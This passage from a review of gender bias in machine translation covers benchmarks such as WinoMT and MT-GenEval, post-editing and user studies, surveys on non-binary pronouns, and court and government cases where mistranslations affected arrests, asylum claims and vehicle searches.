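*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) examines what happens when the source does reveal the gender. It introduces WinoMT, a challenge set, which is a collection of test sentences written to expose one weakness. WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have *la doctora*.

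First, a system translates the sentences. A program then finds the word that corresponds to "doctor" in each translation, and another program works out that word's grammatical gender. The method needs no reference translation. When Stanovsky and colleagues checked the results against native speakers' judgments, they matched 87% of the time, while two speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

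They reported accuracy and two gaps, both based on F1, a score that combines how many people of a gender the system found with how often it was right when it used that gender:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the masculine score, TP is the number of men translated as men, FP the number of women translated as men, and FN the number of men not translated as men. The feminine score works the same way with the genders reversed. ΔG is the masculine score minus the feminine score.

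Suppose a system translates 50 sentences about men and gets 45 right, and 50 about women and gets 25 right. Every error switches the gender. Accuracy is 70%. The masculine F1 is 90 / (90 + 25 + 5) = 0.75, and the feminine F1 is 50 / (50 + 5 + 25) = 0.625. ΔG is therefore 12.5 points.

That may sound modest for a system that misgenders 10% of men and 50% of women. This is because translating a woman as a man lowers both scores, adding a miss to the feminine score and a false alarm to the masculine one. The 50% error rate is a better measure of how the system treats women.

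The other gap, ΔS, compares sentences that fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse, with sentences that go against one, such as a male nurse. Three imaginary systems show why all these scores are necessary, assuming a test with equal numbers of men and women and of stereotyped and unstereotyped roles:

| What the system does | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | 50% | 66.7 | 0 |
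| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Picks a gender at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Microsoft's German translations in 2019 had the best accuracy of any commercial system, 74%, and a ΔG of exactly 0, but a ΔS of 30. Someone who looked only at ΔG, the gap between men and women, would have thought the problem solved. Gaps can also be negative, and Saunders and Byrne warn in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) that a large negative value is as undesirable as a large positive one, so developers shouldn't aim for the lowest possible value.

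Most of the other 2019 results were poor. Google Translate gave the right gender in 53% of the Spanish sentences. Accuracy rose to 64% when Stanovsky and colleagues added the stereotyped adjectives "handsome" before nouns for men and "pretty" before nouns for women, even though the pronoun already gave the system all the information it needed.

WinoMT assumes that the target language has a correct form for every person, which isn't always true. French has no feminine of *soldat*, "soldier", and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look the same without vowel marks. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, note that Russian speakers may consider the feminine word for "doctor" rude and use the masculine for women too. A test that requires the feminine would wrongly count this polite choice as an error. The male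 housekeeper whom ChatGPT called *la governante* is also an awkward example, because the Italian *il governante* normally means "ruler", so a good translator would have needed a different noun.

### Real sentences in matched pairs

WinoMT uses artificial sentences, such as one about a janitor who dislikes a baker, that few people would need to translate. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) instead uses English sentences from Wikipedia, which professionals translated into eight languages. For part of the test, annotators also wrote a version of each sentence with the gender changed. For example, a woman "permanently scarred by dour nuns" became a man scarred by dour monks.

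Another part tests whether a system uses context. In one example, Paul overpowers a man who then wriggles free, and in the next sentence a car runs over "the librarian". Only the first sentence shows that the librarian is a man. The test set balances men and women across jobs that people see as masculine, feminine and neutral.

Currey and colleagues score a translation automatically by comparing it with two human translations that differ only in gender. For the librarian, the wrong Spanish version contains *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*, while the right one has *bibliotecario* and *atropellado*. The system's translation counts as an error if it includes any word found only in the wrong version. This simple method agrees fairly well with human judges, with scores of 0.80 to 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But it misses gender errors that use words not in the wrong version. A system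 that called him *la encargada de la biblioteca*, "the woman in charge of the library", could pass if it got the rest of the sentence right.

A matched pair counts as correct only if the system translates both versions correctly. A system that always used the masculine would score 50% if the sentences were scored separately but 0% if they were scored as pairs.

### Does the system use the pronoun?

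That idea became the main measure in later research. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, paired WinoMT sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" and counted the pairs in which a model got both right in Italian. They tested three dedicated translation models:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% |
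| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% |

A model that picked genders at random would get 25% of the pairs right. OPUS-MT did much worse because it usually chose the same gender whatever the pronoun was. All three models could switch between a male and a female librarian, but none wrote the feminine *la meccanica* when the sentence called a mechanic "she". Most of the successful pairs involved jobs associated with women, so the models followed "he" against a feminine stereotype much more readily than "she" against a masculine one.

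mBART's ordinary accuracy score was 60.9%, but it was right for 83.2% of men and 46.5% of women, which averages about 65%. Counting all 240 WinoMT sentences with no stated gender as errors would explain the difference, both for mBART and for the other two models. If the scores were calculated this way, a system that translated every man and woman correctly could score only about 94%.

In 2026, Manna and colleagues applied the test to decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, which treat the source and the translation as one continuous text. They compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Llama 2 is the general-purpose original, TowerBase is Llama 2 with extra training that included parallel text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase tuned to follow translation instructions.

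| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both right | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Men translated correctly | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Women translated correctly | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Masculine forms when the source says "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

Extra training on translation data made almost no difference, while instruction tuning greatly improved translations about women and made those about men somewhat worse. Because the models share a size and design, this is good evidence that something in the tuning caused the change, though Manna and colleagues couldn't identify which part. Even after tuning, the model was no better at the pairs than mBART, an older and much less popular design.

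They also examined the models' attention, the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others. Attention from the job title to "she" rose most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, before the translations improved. TowerBase may have learned to connect the job title with the pronoun, and TowerInstruct to use that connection when translating. But the evidence is only a correlation, because nobody changed the attention values to see whether the translations changed too.

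Instruction tuning is now standard, so Llama 2 is a poor guide to today's chatbots. The results still show that the masculine default can weaken without a special fix for gender. One overall score isn't enough, since the gain for women came with a loss for men.

### Should the system be unsure?

A good system should be confident about gender when the source reveals it and uncertain when it doesn't. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this using WinoMT sentences with "he", "she" and "they". Instead of taking one translation of each sentence, they drew 128 at random from the model and measured how much they varied. One of their measures is the entropy of the genders:

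H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of sampled translations that use a given gender. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between masculine and feminine gives 1, a 90/10 split gives 0.47, and the same gender every time gives 0. The ideal is 0 for "she" and 1 for "they".

Researchers tested two older translation systems, OPUS-MT and M2M100, in four target languages. Models that were accurate when the gender was clear did not necessarily show enough uncertainty when it was ambiguous. A technique for reducing bias also had separate effects on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences.

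This test treats a 50/50 split as ideal, which makes sense for a model's internal probabilities but doesn't help someone who sees one translation.

### Quality scores can favour one gender

Researchers usually measure general quality separately from gender, but gender can affect the quality score. Suppose a test set pairs "The doctor arrived late" with the Spanish reference *El doctor llegó tarde*. The translation *La doctora llegó tarde* is equally faithful to the English but shares only half its words with the reference. If most references use the masculine, systems that do the same will score higher on metrics based on word overlap.

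Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues write that standard quality measures often fail to capture gender disparities, citing a 2024 critique by Zaranis and colleagues. Developers who use quality scores to choose between versions of a system could therefore favor versions that default to masculine forms without looking at gender at all.

Matched references avoid this problem. Currey and colleagues subtracted the BLEU score for feminine sentences from the score for their masculine counterparts, scoring each against a reference of the correct gender. They found that general quality was correlated with gender. However, BLEU counts matching words, so part of any gap could come from wrongly gendered words rather than other mistakes.

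The Basque study largely avoided that difficulty by translating into Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compared how well systems translated them. The differences were mostly tiny. Five of the 60 comparisons were statistically significant, and two of those five favoured the feminine versions. Chance alone would produce about three significant results. There may be a small effect in some systems, but these results are weak evidence of a general quality gap.

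### From test sentences to real translations

Together these tests are strong evidence of a masculine default, because it appears in different systems, languages and years. The evidence on current models is weaker. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the chatbots in the Basque test, already have successors, and a model's score can change with its prompt. The Basque study also fixed the models' settings to remove most randomness, which makes its results easier to repeat but less representative of ordinary use.

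The tests also cover a narrow part of translation. WinoMT, MT-GenEval and the 436-occupation test all start from English, where the clue to gender is usually a pronoun. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) is an exception, with 704 Hindi sentences in which verbs, adjectives and postpositions can reveal the gender. A system translating these into English has to infer "he" or "she" from a word ending, which tests that start from English don't measure. Most challenge sets also use isolated sentences and recognise only two genders. A system that translated "they" as a man half the time and a woman half the time would score as perfectly balanced on a GRAPE test that uses an even split as its reference, but it would never represent a non-binary person.

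Controlled tests differ from real texts most in how often each occupation appears. Before generating their texts, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues searched over 250,000 real texts for jobs with no stated gender. They found usable examples for only 43 of the 436 occupations. This suggests that a test covering every occupation equally gives a lot of weight to jobs that people rarely translate texts about.

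Google's users translate about a trillion words a month, or perhaps 50 billion sentences. If one sentence in a thousand forced a choice of gender and the system chose wrongly half the time, it would make 25 million errors a month. If only one in a million did, it would make 25,000. The system's test scores would be the same in both cases, and they would not measure which users received the errors or how long they spent correcting them.

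## Experiments and surveys with people who use translations

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra work the masculine default causes. In *What the Harm?*, they had 88 people correct output from Google Translate, and compared the work of making it feminine with the work of making it masculine. Other researchers have tested whether ordinary readers notice translation errors, or asked non-binary people how software should translate their pronouns.

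### Correcting the same text for a woman and for a man

The experiment simulated a situation in which someone puts a text about themselves through Google Translate and then corrects the result, a task known as post-editing. The texts were translated from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Participants were told to make only essential corrections and whether the people in the text were women or men.

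Most of the texts were sentences from Wikipedia biographies that didn't reveal anyone's gender, such as one about an assistant professor called Hatoyama. Another set came from TED talks in which speakers referred to themselves, as in "I immediately began to doubt myself". For these texts, one participant made Google's translation feminine and another made the same translation masculine. A further set of Wikipedia sentences did state the gender in English ("She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore"), and Google translated the "she" and "he" versions separately.

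Each participant corrected about 30 sentences, half into feminine forms and half into masculine. Because everyone worked under both conditions (a within-subjects design), a slow or fussy editor added time to both totals. Some participants started with the feminine versions and others with the masculine ones, to spread the effects of practice and tiredness across both. Nobody corrected the same translation twice, because remembering it would have made the second attempt easier.

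The editing software recorded the time spent on each sentence. Savoldi and colleagues also calculated HTER, which counts edits relative to the length of the corrected text:

HTER = 100 × edits / words in the corrected translation

Changing *El doctor llegó tarde* to *La doctora llegó tarde* replaces two of the four words, so the HTER is 50. The times below are in hours and minutes and cover 250 sentences.

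| Texts and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 |
| Italian, TED talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| Italian, biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 |
| Spanish, biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 |
| German, biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 |
| Italian, biographies (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 |
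| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 |

The paper prints 5.47 for the German masculine HTER, the same as for Italian, but this must be a mistake, because only 2.54 fits the paper's average and its statement that the feminine figure was 515% higher. The paper also says that feminine versions took twice the time and four times the edits. Its averages give about twice the time, but only 3.2 times the edits.

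Even the doubling of time probably overstates the difference for a real user, because the researchers counted zero time for any sentence that needed no change. On average, editors changed 221 of the 250 feminine sentences but only 64 of the masculine ones. A real user would still have to read the other 186 masculine sentences to decide that they needed no change. If checking each unchanged sentence took ten seconds, the averages would be about 2:32 for the feminine version and 1:39 for the masculine, so the feminine version would take about one and a half times as long.

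The students were Italian high-school pupils with good English. They worked faster than the professionals and changed little except gendered words, while the professionals also fixed clumsy phrasing in both the feminine and masculine versions. Savoldi and colleagues say the gender gap was wider for students, whose edits gave the feminine versions a 636% higher HTER than the masculine ones, compared with 202% for professionals. But in both groups, the gap was about 11 points of HTER and about 100 minutes. The students' percentage was higher because they edited the masculine versions so little.

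A masculine default alone would produce a gap close to 11 points. The translated biographical sentences averaged 17 words in Italian, and about 2.4 words in each reference translation showed gender. Changing 2.4 words out of 17 gives an HTER of 14, so Google Translate had probably put most of the gendered words in the masculine.

The gap shrank to 3 points when the English stated the gender, although those sentences had almost twice as many gendered words. Google Translate was therefore using the pronoun much of the time. Still, 142 feminine sentences needed changes, compared with 83 masculine ones.

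### Who pays for the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues estimated what the difference would cost a client who hired a translator to do the correcting. Some agencies set the price by HTER. On one published price list, the client pays 35% of the normal rate per word for an HTER up to 10, and 40% for an HTER between 10 and 20. The three Italian sets that professionals corrected averaged 5,629 English words each. At a normal rate of €0.09 per word, the feminine version would cost €202.63 to correct and the masculine version €177.30.

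The estimate shows how a cost could arise, but the €25 difference is fairly arbitrary because it depends on the feminine average, 10.92, falling just above 10. Two of the three sets had a feminine HTER of about 8, so an agency that priced each set separately would charge extra only for the biographies, adding roughly €19 to a total bill of more than €530. An agency that priced each sentence separately might charge a larger premium, because the list gives the biggest discount for sentences with no edits, and most masculine sentences had none.

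If the agency instead charges a fixed price per word, the client pays €177.30 for either version and the translator does the extra work unpaid. Women would still often do this work, since they made up 77% of the professional translators in the experiment. A woman who corrects her own biography also loses time doing so.

### Do bias scores predict the extra work?

Savoldi and colleagues also checked whether an automatic bias score could have predicted these results. They scored each translation with BLEU against a feminine reference and a masculine one, and took the difference. Across individual sentences, this difference had a correlation of −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time. A perfect match would be −1, since a lower BLEU score should mean more work. They concluded that existing bias scores might not reliably reflect the harm to users.

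That is a fair conclusion about single sentences, for which BLEU is a crude measure. BLEU reflected the extra work much better across whole sets of texts. For the five sets that professionals corrected, the feminine BLEU score was lower than the masculine one by 4.5% for the texts with stated gender, 14.6% for the TED talks, and 20.2%, 23.0% and 25.3% for the Spanish, Italian and German biographies. Ranking the sets by the percentage of extra edits or extra time gives the same order. Five sets are too few to prove much, but a developer could have used BLEU here to identify the texts that caused the most extra work.

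The scores were less useful for judging how serious the problem was. The German feminine versions took more than four times as long, but the difference in BLEU was only 25%. COMET, the neural quality score, differed by about 4% or less in every set.

### How far the result extends

The experiment is good evidence of a quality-of-service gap, a difference in how well a system works for different groups. For the texts with no stated gender, only the required gender changed, while the English, the machine translation and the task stayed the same. The result also doesn't depend on which default is fair. Someone who agrees with the Real Academia Española that the masculine covers everybody would still have to correct a biography that calls a particular woman *profesor*.

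The size of the gap is much less certain outside the experiment, because every sentence tested contained at least one word that had to show gender. Savoldi and colleagues reply that bias in other texts would be harder to detect, and they are right about the direction of the bias. But in a text with one gendered word per hundred, correcting that word would add only about one point of HTER. The figures therefore apply better to biographies and CVs than to recipes or news about interest rates.

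The results also come from a single system. Savoldi and colleagues left out chatbots because most people still used conventional translation systems, and because users would have to know about the bias before asking for a particular gender. A woman who tells a chatbot that the text is about her might have less to correct, but the experiment didn't test this.

The extra work need not always fall on women. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues gave four systems an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting, as a boy, to be a sexy dancer in music videos. DeepL and Google Translate made the dancer a woman in German, although the Italian was clearly masculine. ChatGPT and Gemini got the gender right. Texts about dancers and nannies might produce a smaller gap than texts about professors, or even reverse it.

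### Would an ordinary reader notice?

Savoldi and colleagues' participants knew they had to check gender and could read both languages, but many people who use MT can read only one. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 452 visitors to a museum in Washington, D.C., coped with faulty translations from Spanish into English. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker look for a lost item by reading her messages with English translations and choosing which of two pictures showed the place she meant.

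Two of the four translations contained errors. In one message she described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". The error pointed visitors towards a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings. Visitors with no Spanish didn't rate any of the faulty translations significantly worse than the correct ones, even when the English was odd. Misleading errors led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but the type of error had no significant effect on anyone's confidence. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, and the researchers divided them among three kinds of error, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to spot mistakes.

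Xiao and colleagues think people who didn't know the source language relied on bad translations because they had no way to check them, not because they trusted them. This seems plausible in a museum game, where visitors had to pick a picture and nothing bad happened if they were wrong. It may apply less to a patient reading a medicine leaflet, who could ask a pharmacist.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish to decide whether each of 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance was safe to send to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the translations were good enough to share, and participants recognised these better than they recognised the bad ones.

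The participants then decided again with one of four kinds of help. Highlighting possible errors brought no significant improvement. A language model's written comments helped, and so did back-translation (translating the Spanish back into English). A table of questions about the message helped most, with answers from the original English beside answers from the back-translation.

Neither experiment tested gender errors, which would probably be hard to catch in both situations because a guessed "he" reads as naturally as a correct one. Back-translation can also hide these errors. If a woman writes "I am a friend" and the system produces the masculine *soy amigo*, translating it back gives "I am a friend". The question table relies on back-translation and would miss this error. The post-editing experiment therefore measured the extra work for people who can find the mistakes. People who can't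 find them spend no time on corrections, but may send out a text that refers to them with the wrong gender.

### Translating newer pronouns

The post-editing experiment covered only feminine and masculine forms. Savoldi and colleagues left out non-binary language because participants would have differed in how well they knew it, and because unfamiliar forms take effort to write regardless of the system's output.

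In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translate English sentences containing singular "they" or neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ey". Native speakers of five other languages checked the results. When the systems translated "xe" or "ey" instead of copying it, they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. Sometimes they didn't recognise a pronoun, so "Olivia found eir ring" became a German sentence in which Olivia finds "an Eir-ring". When translating into English, the systems turned the neutral Danish pronoun *hen* into "he" about 72% of the time and never into "they".

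The researchers then surveyed people through queer organisations. The paper's introduction counts 49 respondents and its results section 44, from whom the researchers removed anyone under 18. Respondents could choose one or more of these policies:

- avoid pronouns in the translation
- copy the original pronoun
- use a pronoun in the target language that matches the person's identity
- list several possible pronouns

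Using a matching pronoun was the most popular choice, but there was no consensus, and many respondents preferred to avoid gender. For the sentence "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy," some respondents repeated Liam's name in German, some rearranged the sentence so that it needed no pronoun, and others wrote *die Person* ("the person") or used the neopronoun *dey*.

Some respondents gave only a gendered pronoun in their own language, such as the German *er* ("he"), but a neutral one in English. A system that always translated *er* as "he" would misgender these people in English, even though it had translated the word correctly. A general rule is therefore hard to design, because the right pronoun can depend on facts about the person that the text may not contain.

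The survey was too small and its respondents too selectively chosen to show how common each preference is. But it shows that people affected by these translations disagree, so a developer can't assume one neutral form would satisfy them all.

### Gender-fair German

In *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation*, Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues (2023) went beyond a survey and involved people in designing a system. They wanted it to produce gender-fair German but realised they didn't know which kind, so they held a three-day workshop in Austria with 21 people: ten translators, six MT experts, and five queer and non-binary people. Some had more than one of these roles.

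Participants discussed bad translations, described an ideal future, and rewrote profiles of characters such as Peter Pan and the Little Mermaid in gender-fair language. The mermaid was difficult because the German word, *Meerjungfrau*, contains "maiden", which a system that changed only pronouns and job titles would have missed. One solution was *Meerwesen*, "sea being".

The main choice was between inclusive forms, which make all genders visible, and neutral forms, which remove gender. When 20 participants voted, they split evenly. They also disagreed about the details. German writers have several options for "reader": the colon in *Leser:innen* is meant to include everyone, *Lesens* is neutral, and *Lesernin* belongs to a proposed additional grammatical gender. *Lesens* is easy to pronounce but looks like a German genitive and doesn't distinguish one reader from several. The additional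 gender keeps that distinction, but using it to translate an English "they" could assign a particular gender to someone whose gender the writer had left unstated.

The groups also wanted different things from the technology. Translators and MT experts hoped for standards, which would help translators justify their choices to clients and make systems easier to train. But non-binary people are still developing these forms, and an early standard could exclude some of them. When the organisers asked the groups to describe a utopia, the queer and non-binary group said they wanted respect, sensitivity and "just to be able to exist".

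A workshop of 21 people was useful for finding requirements that a test set wouldn't cover. One was that a translation shouldn't reveal that a person is non-binary when they haven't chosen to say so, which even an accurate special pronoun could do. Participants concluded that "one size fails all" and asked for software that lets users choose the form. The workshop can't show what German speakers in general prefer, because it was small and the organisers reached many of the participants through their own networks.

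More recent systems still struggle to produce such forms. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested language models on 806 English sentences that called for inclusive French, such as the pronoun *iel*. The models rarely produced it, although prompts with moral or linguistic guidance helped somewhat. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) found that models translating English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek could recognise when neutral wording was appropriate, but couldn't produce it consistently. Users therefore still have to do much of the work themselves. *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) compared gender-fair post-editing with translating from scratch and found that post-editing saved time but not effort. This suggests that the hours recorded in the earlier experiment may not fully reflect the effort of correcting a translation.

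Piergentili found a similar wish for control at an Italian e-learning company while developing tools for gender-neutral writing. The people involved wanted to direct the software, understand its changes and use it within their existing programs.

Giving users the choice works best when they are translating a text about themselves. A journalist translating an article about a non-binary musician may not know which pronoun the musician uses in German, and the musician may never see the settings. Lauscher and colleagues recommend leaving the choice to users who know the pronouns of the people in the text. Otherwise, they suggest the system avoid gendered wording where it can.

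## Case reports from governments, courts and hospitals

Officials use machine translation on other people's words, then decide whether to arrest someone, search a car or admit a refugee. Unlike someone who translates their own biography, the people affected may be unable to correct the result. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from court rulings, internal manuals and news stories about particular people. These sources can show that a translation harmed someone and how, but not how often this happens, because judges and reporters rarely hear about translations that worked or errors that nobody noticed.

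Some of the errors may reflect bias, meaning that the software works worse for one group than for another. Others are ordinary mistakes that would have been harmless between friends but did damage because the reader had power over the writer.

### An arrest over a greeting

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, then released him when they discovered the mistake during his interrogation (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*).

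The police confirmed the mistaken arrest. According to The Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, but the police would neither confirm nor deny this. Magid writes that officers connected the translation with the bulldozer because attackers had used such vehicles before.

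The cause of the error is uncertain. Readers commenting on the linguistics blog Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) pointed out that the caption was a single colloquial word, roughly "may He give them a good morning". It differs by one letter from a word about slaughtering them. Another reader found a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning". The software may have failed because it had learned mostly from formal Arabic, which would mean that people who write as they speak were getting a worse service, but one caption can't establish that.

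The error was serious because the police treated the words "hurt them" under a picture of a man drinking coffee as a threat, and arrested him before he could explain. A friend who saw the post would have laughed or asked what he meant, and any Arabic speaker could have prevented the arrest in a few seconds.

### Reading refugees' posts

In 2019 journalists published parts of a manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides many immigration cases. In it, USCIS told officers that the "most efficient approach" to foreign-language social media posts was to use a free online translator, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, had obtained the manual through a public records request, according to ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators*.

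The manual applied to people whose spouse or parent already had refugee status. The United States admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of all refugees that year. USCIS didn't say whether officers used the same procedure for anyone else. The essay in The Gradient that connects this vetting with the Cold War describes the manual as if it covered travellers and immigrants in general. The document doesn't show that it did.

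ProPublica asked language professors to compare Google's translations of casual tweets with their own. In one Urdu tweet, the writer recalled being spanked a lot and getting a lot of love from their parents. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." A Persian joke about Iranian officials with relatives in the West included the question "Whose child lives in America?", which Google translated as "When will you taste America?" These are a few selected examples from an older system, but they are the kind of text that officers were reading. Mistakes could also help an applicant by hiding a real threat.

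USCIS had reason to expect errors, because a draft internal review of a pilot programme had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient", and another review found that two cases needed a native Arabic speaker who knew the region. In its manual, USCIS acknowledged that online translators sometimes fail on dialect and slang, but left each officer to decide when to ask for an expert. An officer who can't read the language has little basis for that decision, since a wrong translation can look sensible.

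The agency replied that it would not refuse a refugee because of social media posts alone. ProPublica did not identify anyone the agency had refused because of a mistranslation, so the manual is evidence only of a risk. Any actual harm would be hard to discover, however. Refugees can ask the agency to review a refusal, but their advocates say it usually gives few details of its reasons, so refugees may never see the translation they need to correct.

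### Asylum files

US rules require asylum seekers to submit a full English translation of every foreign-language document, with a signed statement that the translator is competent and the translation accurate. An officer could read an applicant's posts through Google Translate, while the applicant had to supply certified translations. Applicants who can't afford a translator may use an app anyway.

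In the best-known case, the translation of an Afghan woman's sworn statement changed every "I" to "we". The authorities rejected her application, as Respond Crisis Translation recounts in *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*. Such an error is easy to make in Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, because the verb ending usually shows who did something, and in writing "I went" and "we went" differ by one letter. In English, the change makes one woman's experience into a group's, and an official may then find that her written statement doesn't match what she said in an interview.

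Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators, describes a woman who reported abuse by *mi jefe*. The phrase literally means "my boss", but many Spanish speakers use it for their father. *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (The Star, 2023) also reports names translated as months of the year, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns.

These reports are less independent than they look. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) opens with one crisis translator's experience in 2020, and Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* repeats that article's "I" and "we" case. The Star relies on the founder of Respond Crisis Translation. The group has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, so it is well placed to see such errors, but it also campaigns against unsupervised MT. Its own *AI Machine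 Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* claims only that mistranslation led to the rejection of at least one Afghan refugee in the past year. The 40% figure in some coverage is one translator's estimate. Asylum files are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the pronoun mattered to the official who refused the woman's claim.

If the account is accurate, all three explanations probably apply. Translating "I" as "we" is an ordinary error, it is more likely in languages with little training text, and it became serious because asylum officials look for inconsistencies.

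A British case shows that an accurate translation can also cause trouble. In *AA v SOSHD*, which a tribunal decided on 5 October 2026, a man appealing against the refusal of his asylum claim relied on a letter from a witness who had known him in Egypt. The judge noticed that it ended with an offer to adapt it into a formal affidavit or make the wording more neutral. The witness had said that his daughter translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, the witness explained that he had written it in Arabic, ChatGPT had translated it, and his daughter had compared the two versions.

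Lee (2026) reports in *AA v SOSHD* that nobody alleged a mistranslation or argued that the letter deserved less weight because of ChatGPT. But the judge criticised the man's solicitors for filing it without noticing the leftover line of chatbot text, which could have made a truthful witness look as if a machine had invented his evidence. The man was there in person and the judge asked him about it, so he had a chance to explain, which the Afghan woman may not have had.

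### Permission to search a car

US courts have examined MT more closely than any other part of government because police use it to ask drivers for permission to search their cars. Police don't need a warrant if the driver agrees, but prosecutors then have to prove that the driver understood the question and agreed freely.

In 2017 a Kansas trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. The trooper testified that he had asked to search the car and that Cruz-Zamora had answered "yeah, yeah, go". The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

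Google translated a trooper's question, "Can I search the car?", as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* The verb *buscar* means "search" in the sense of "look for", so the driver may have thought the trooper was asking to look for the car that the driver had just got out of. This is an ordinary error, caused by the two meanings of the English word. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when the driver said he didn't understand. Nobody had kept a record of what the trooper typed or what Google returned.

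In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that prosecutors had not proved consent, and it excluded the drugs from evidence. Prosecutors argued that the trooper had reasonably relied on Google's mistranslation. The court disagreed, partly because the trooper had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, but it accepted that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or a destination.

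*Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021) concerns a stop in December 2018, when a trooper and a driver passed a phone back and forth and spoke into it. Google left many of the driver's long answers untranslated. It translated another as "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". A large toy bear was in the back of the car, so he may have been describing his luggage accurately.

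The trooper had a Spanish consent form in his vehicle but didn't use it. He asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage, and the driver said *sí*. The trooper then pointed to a bag and gestured for him to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana. A panel of judges first ruled that the driver had consented. A larger group from the same court reheard the case and decided, based on the same recording, that he hadn't.

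Courts sometimes rule against the driver. *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025) upheld a search in Kentucky, where a trooper typed short, direct questions into a translation app and the driver answered in English without apparent confusion. The driver nodded when the trooper asked to search. His lawyers produced screenshots of the app translating "search" with the Spanish word for "register", but the court found no evidence that this error had happened at the roadside. If the word was *registrar*, the screenshots were poor evidence of an error, because that verb also means "search" and is commonly used for police searches, though nobody arguing about the translation seems to have noticed this.

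The missing record counted against the prosecutors in Kansas, but in Kentucky it was the driver who suffered from the lack of any proof of an error, and who is serving a nine-year sentence. This is partly because the Kentucky appeal judges could overturn the lower court's findings only if they were clearly wrong. But a driver who sees only the Spanish side of the screen would also struggle to prove that it didn't match the English. A saved copy of each question and translation would have helped both courts.

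Slator reports in *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* that in October 2021 a Pennsylvania judge wrote that Google Translate had "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error" and was not an adequate way to ask for consent. The judge still refused to exclude a package of fentanyl from evidence.

### Would better translation help?

Paullada argues in The Gradient that more accurate systems "will not meaningfully disrupt stark power imbalances". The officer still decides whose words to translate, which tool to use and what looks suspicious, and the applicant still can't see the result or demand a second opinion. Better MT could even increase those imbalances, because a government that can cheaply read everyone's posts has less reason to read only a few.

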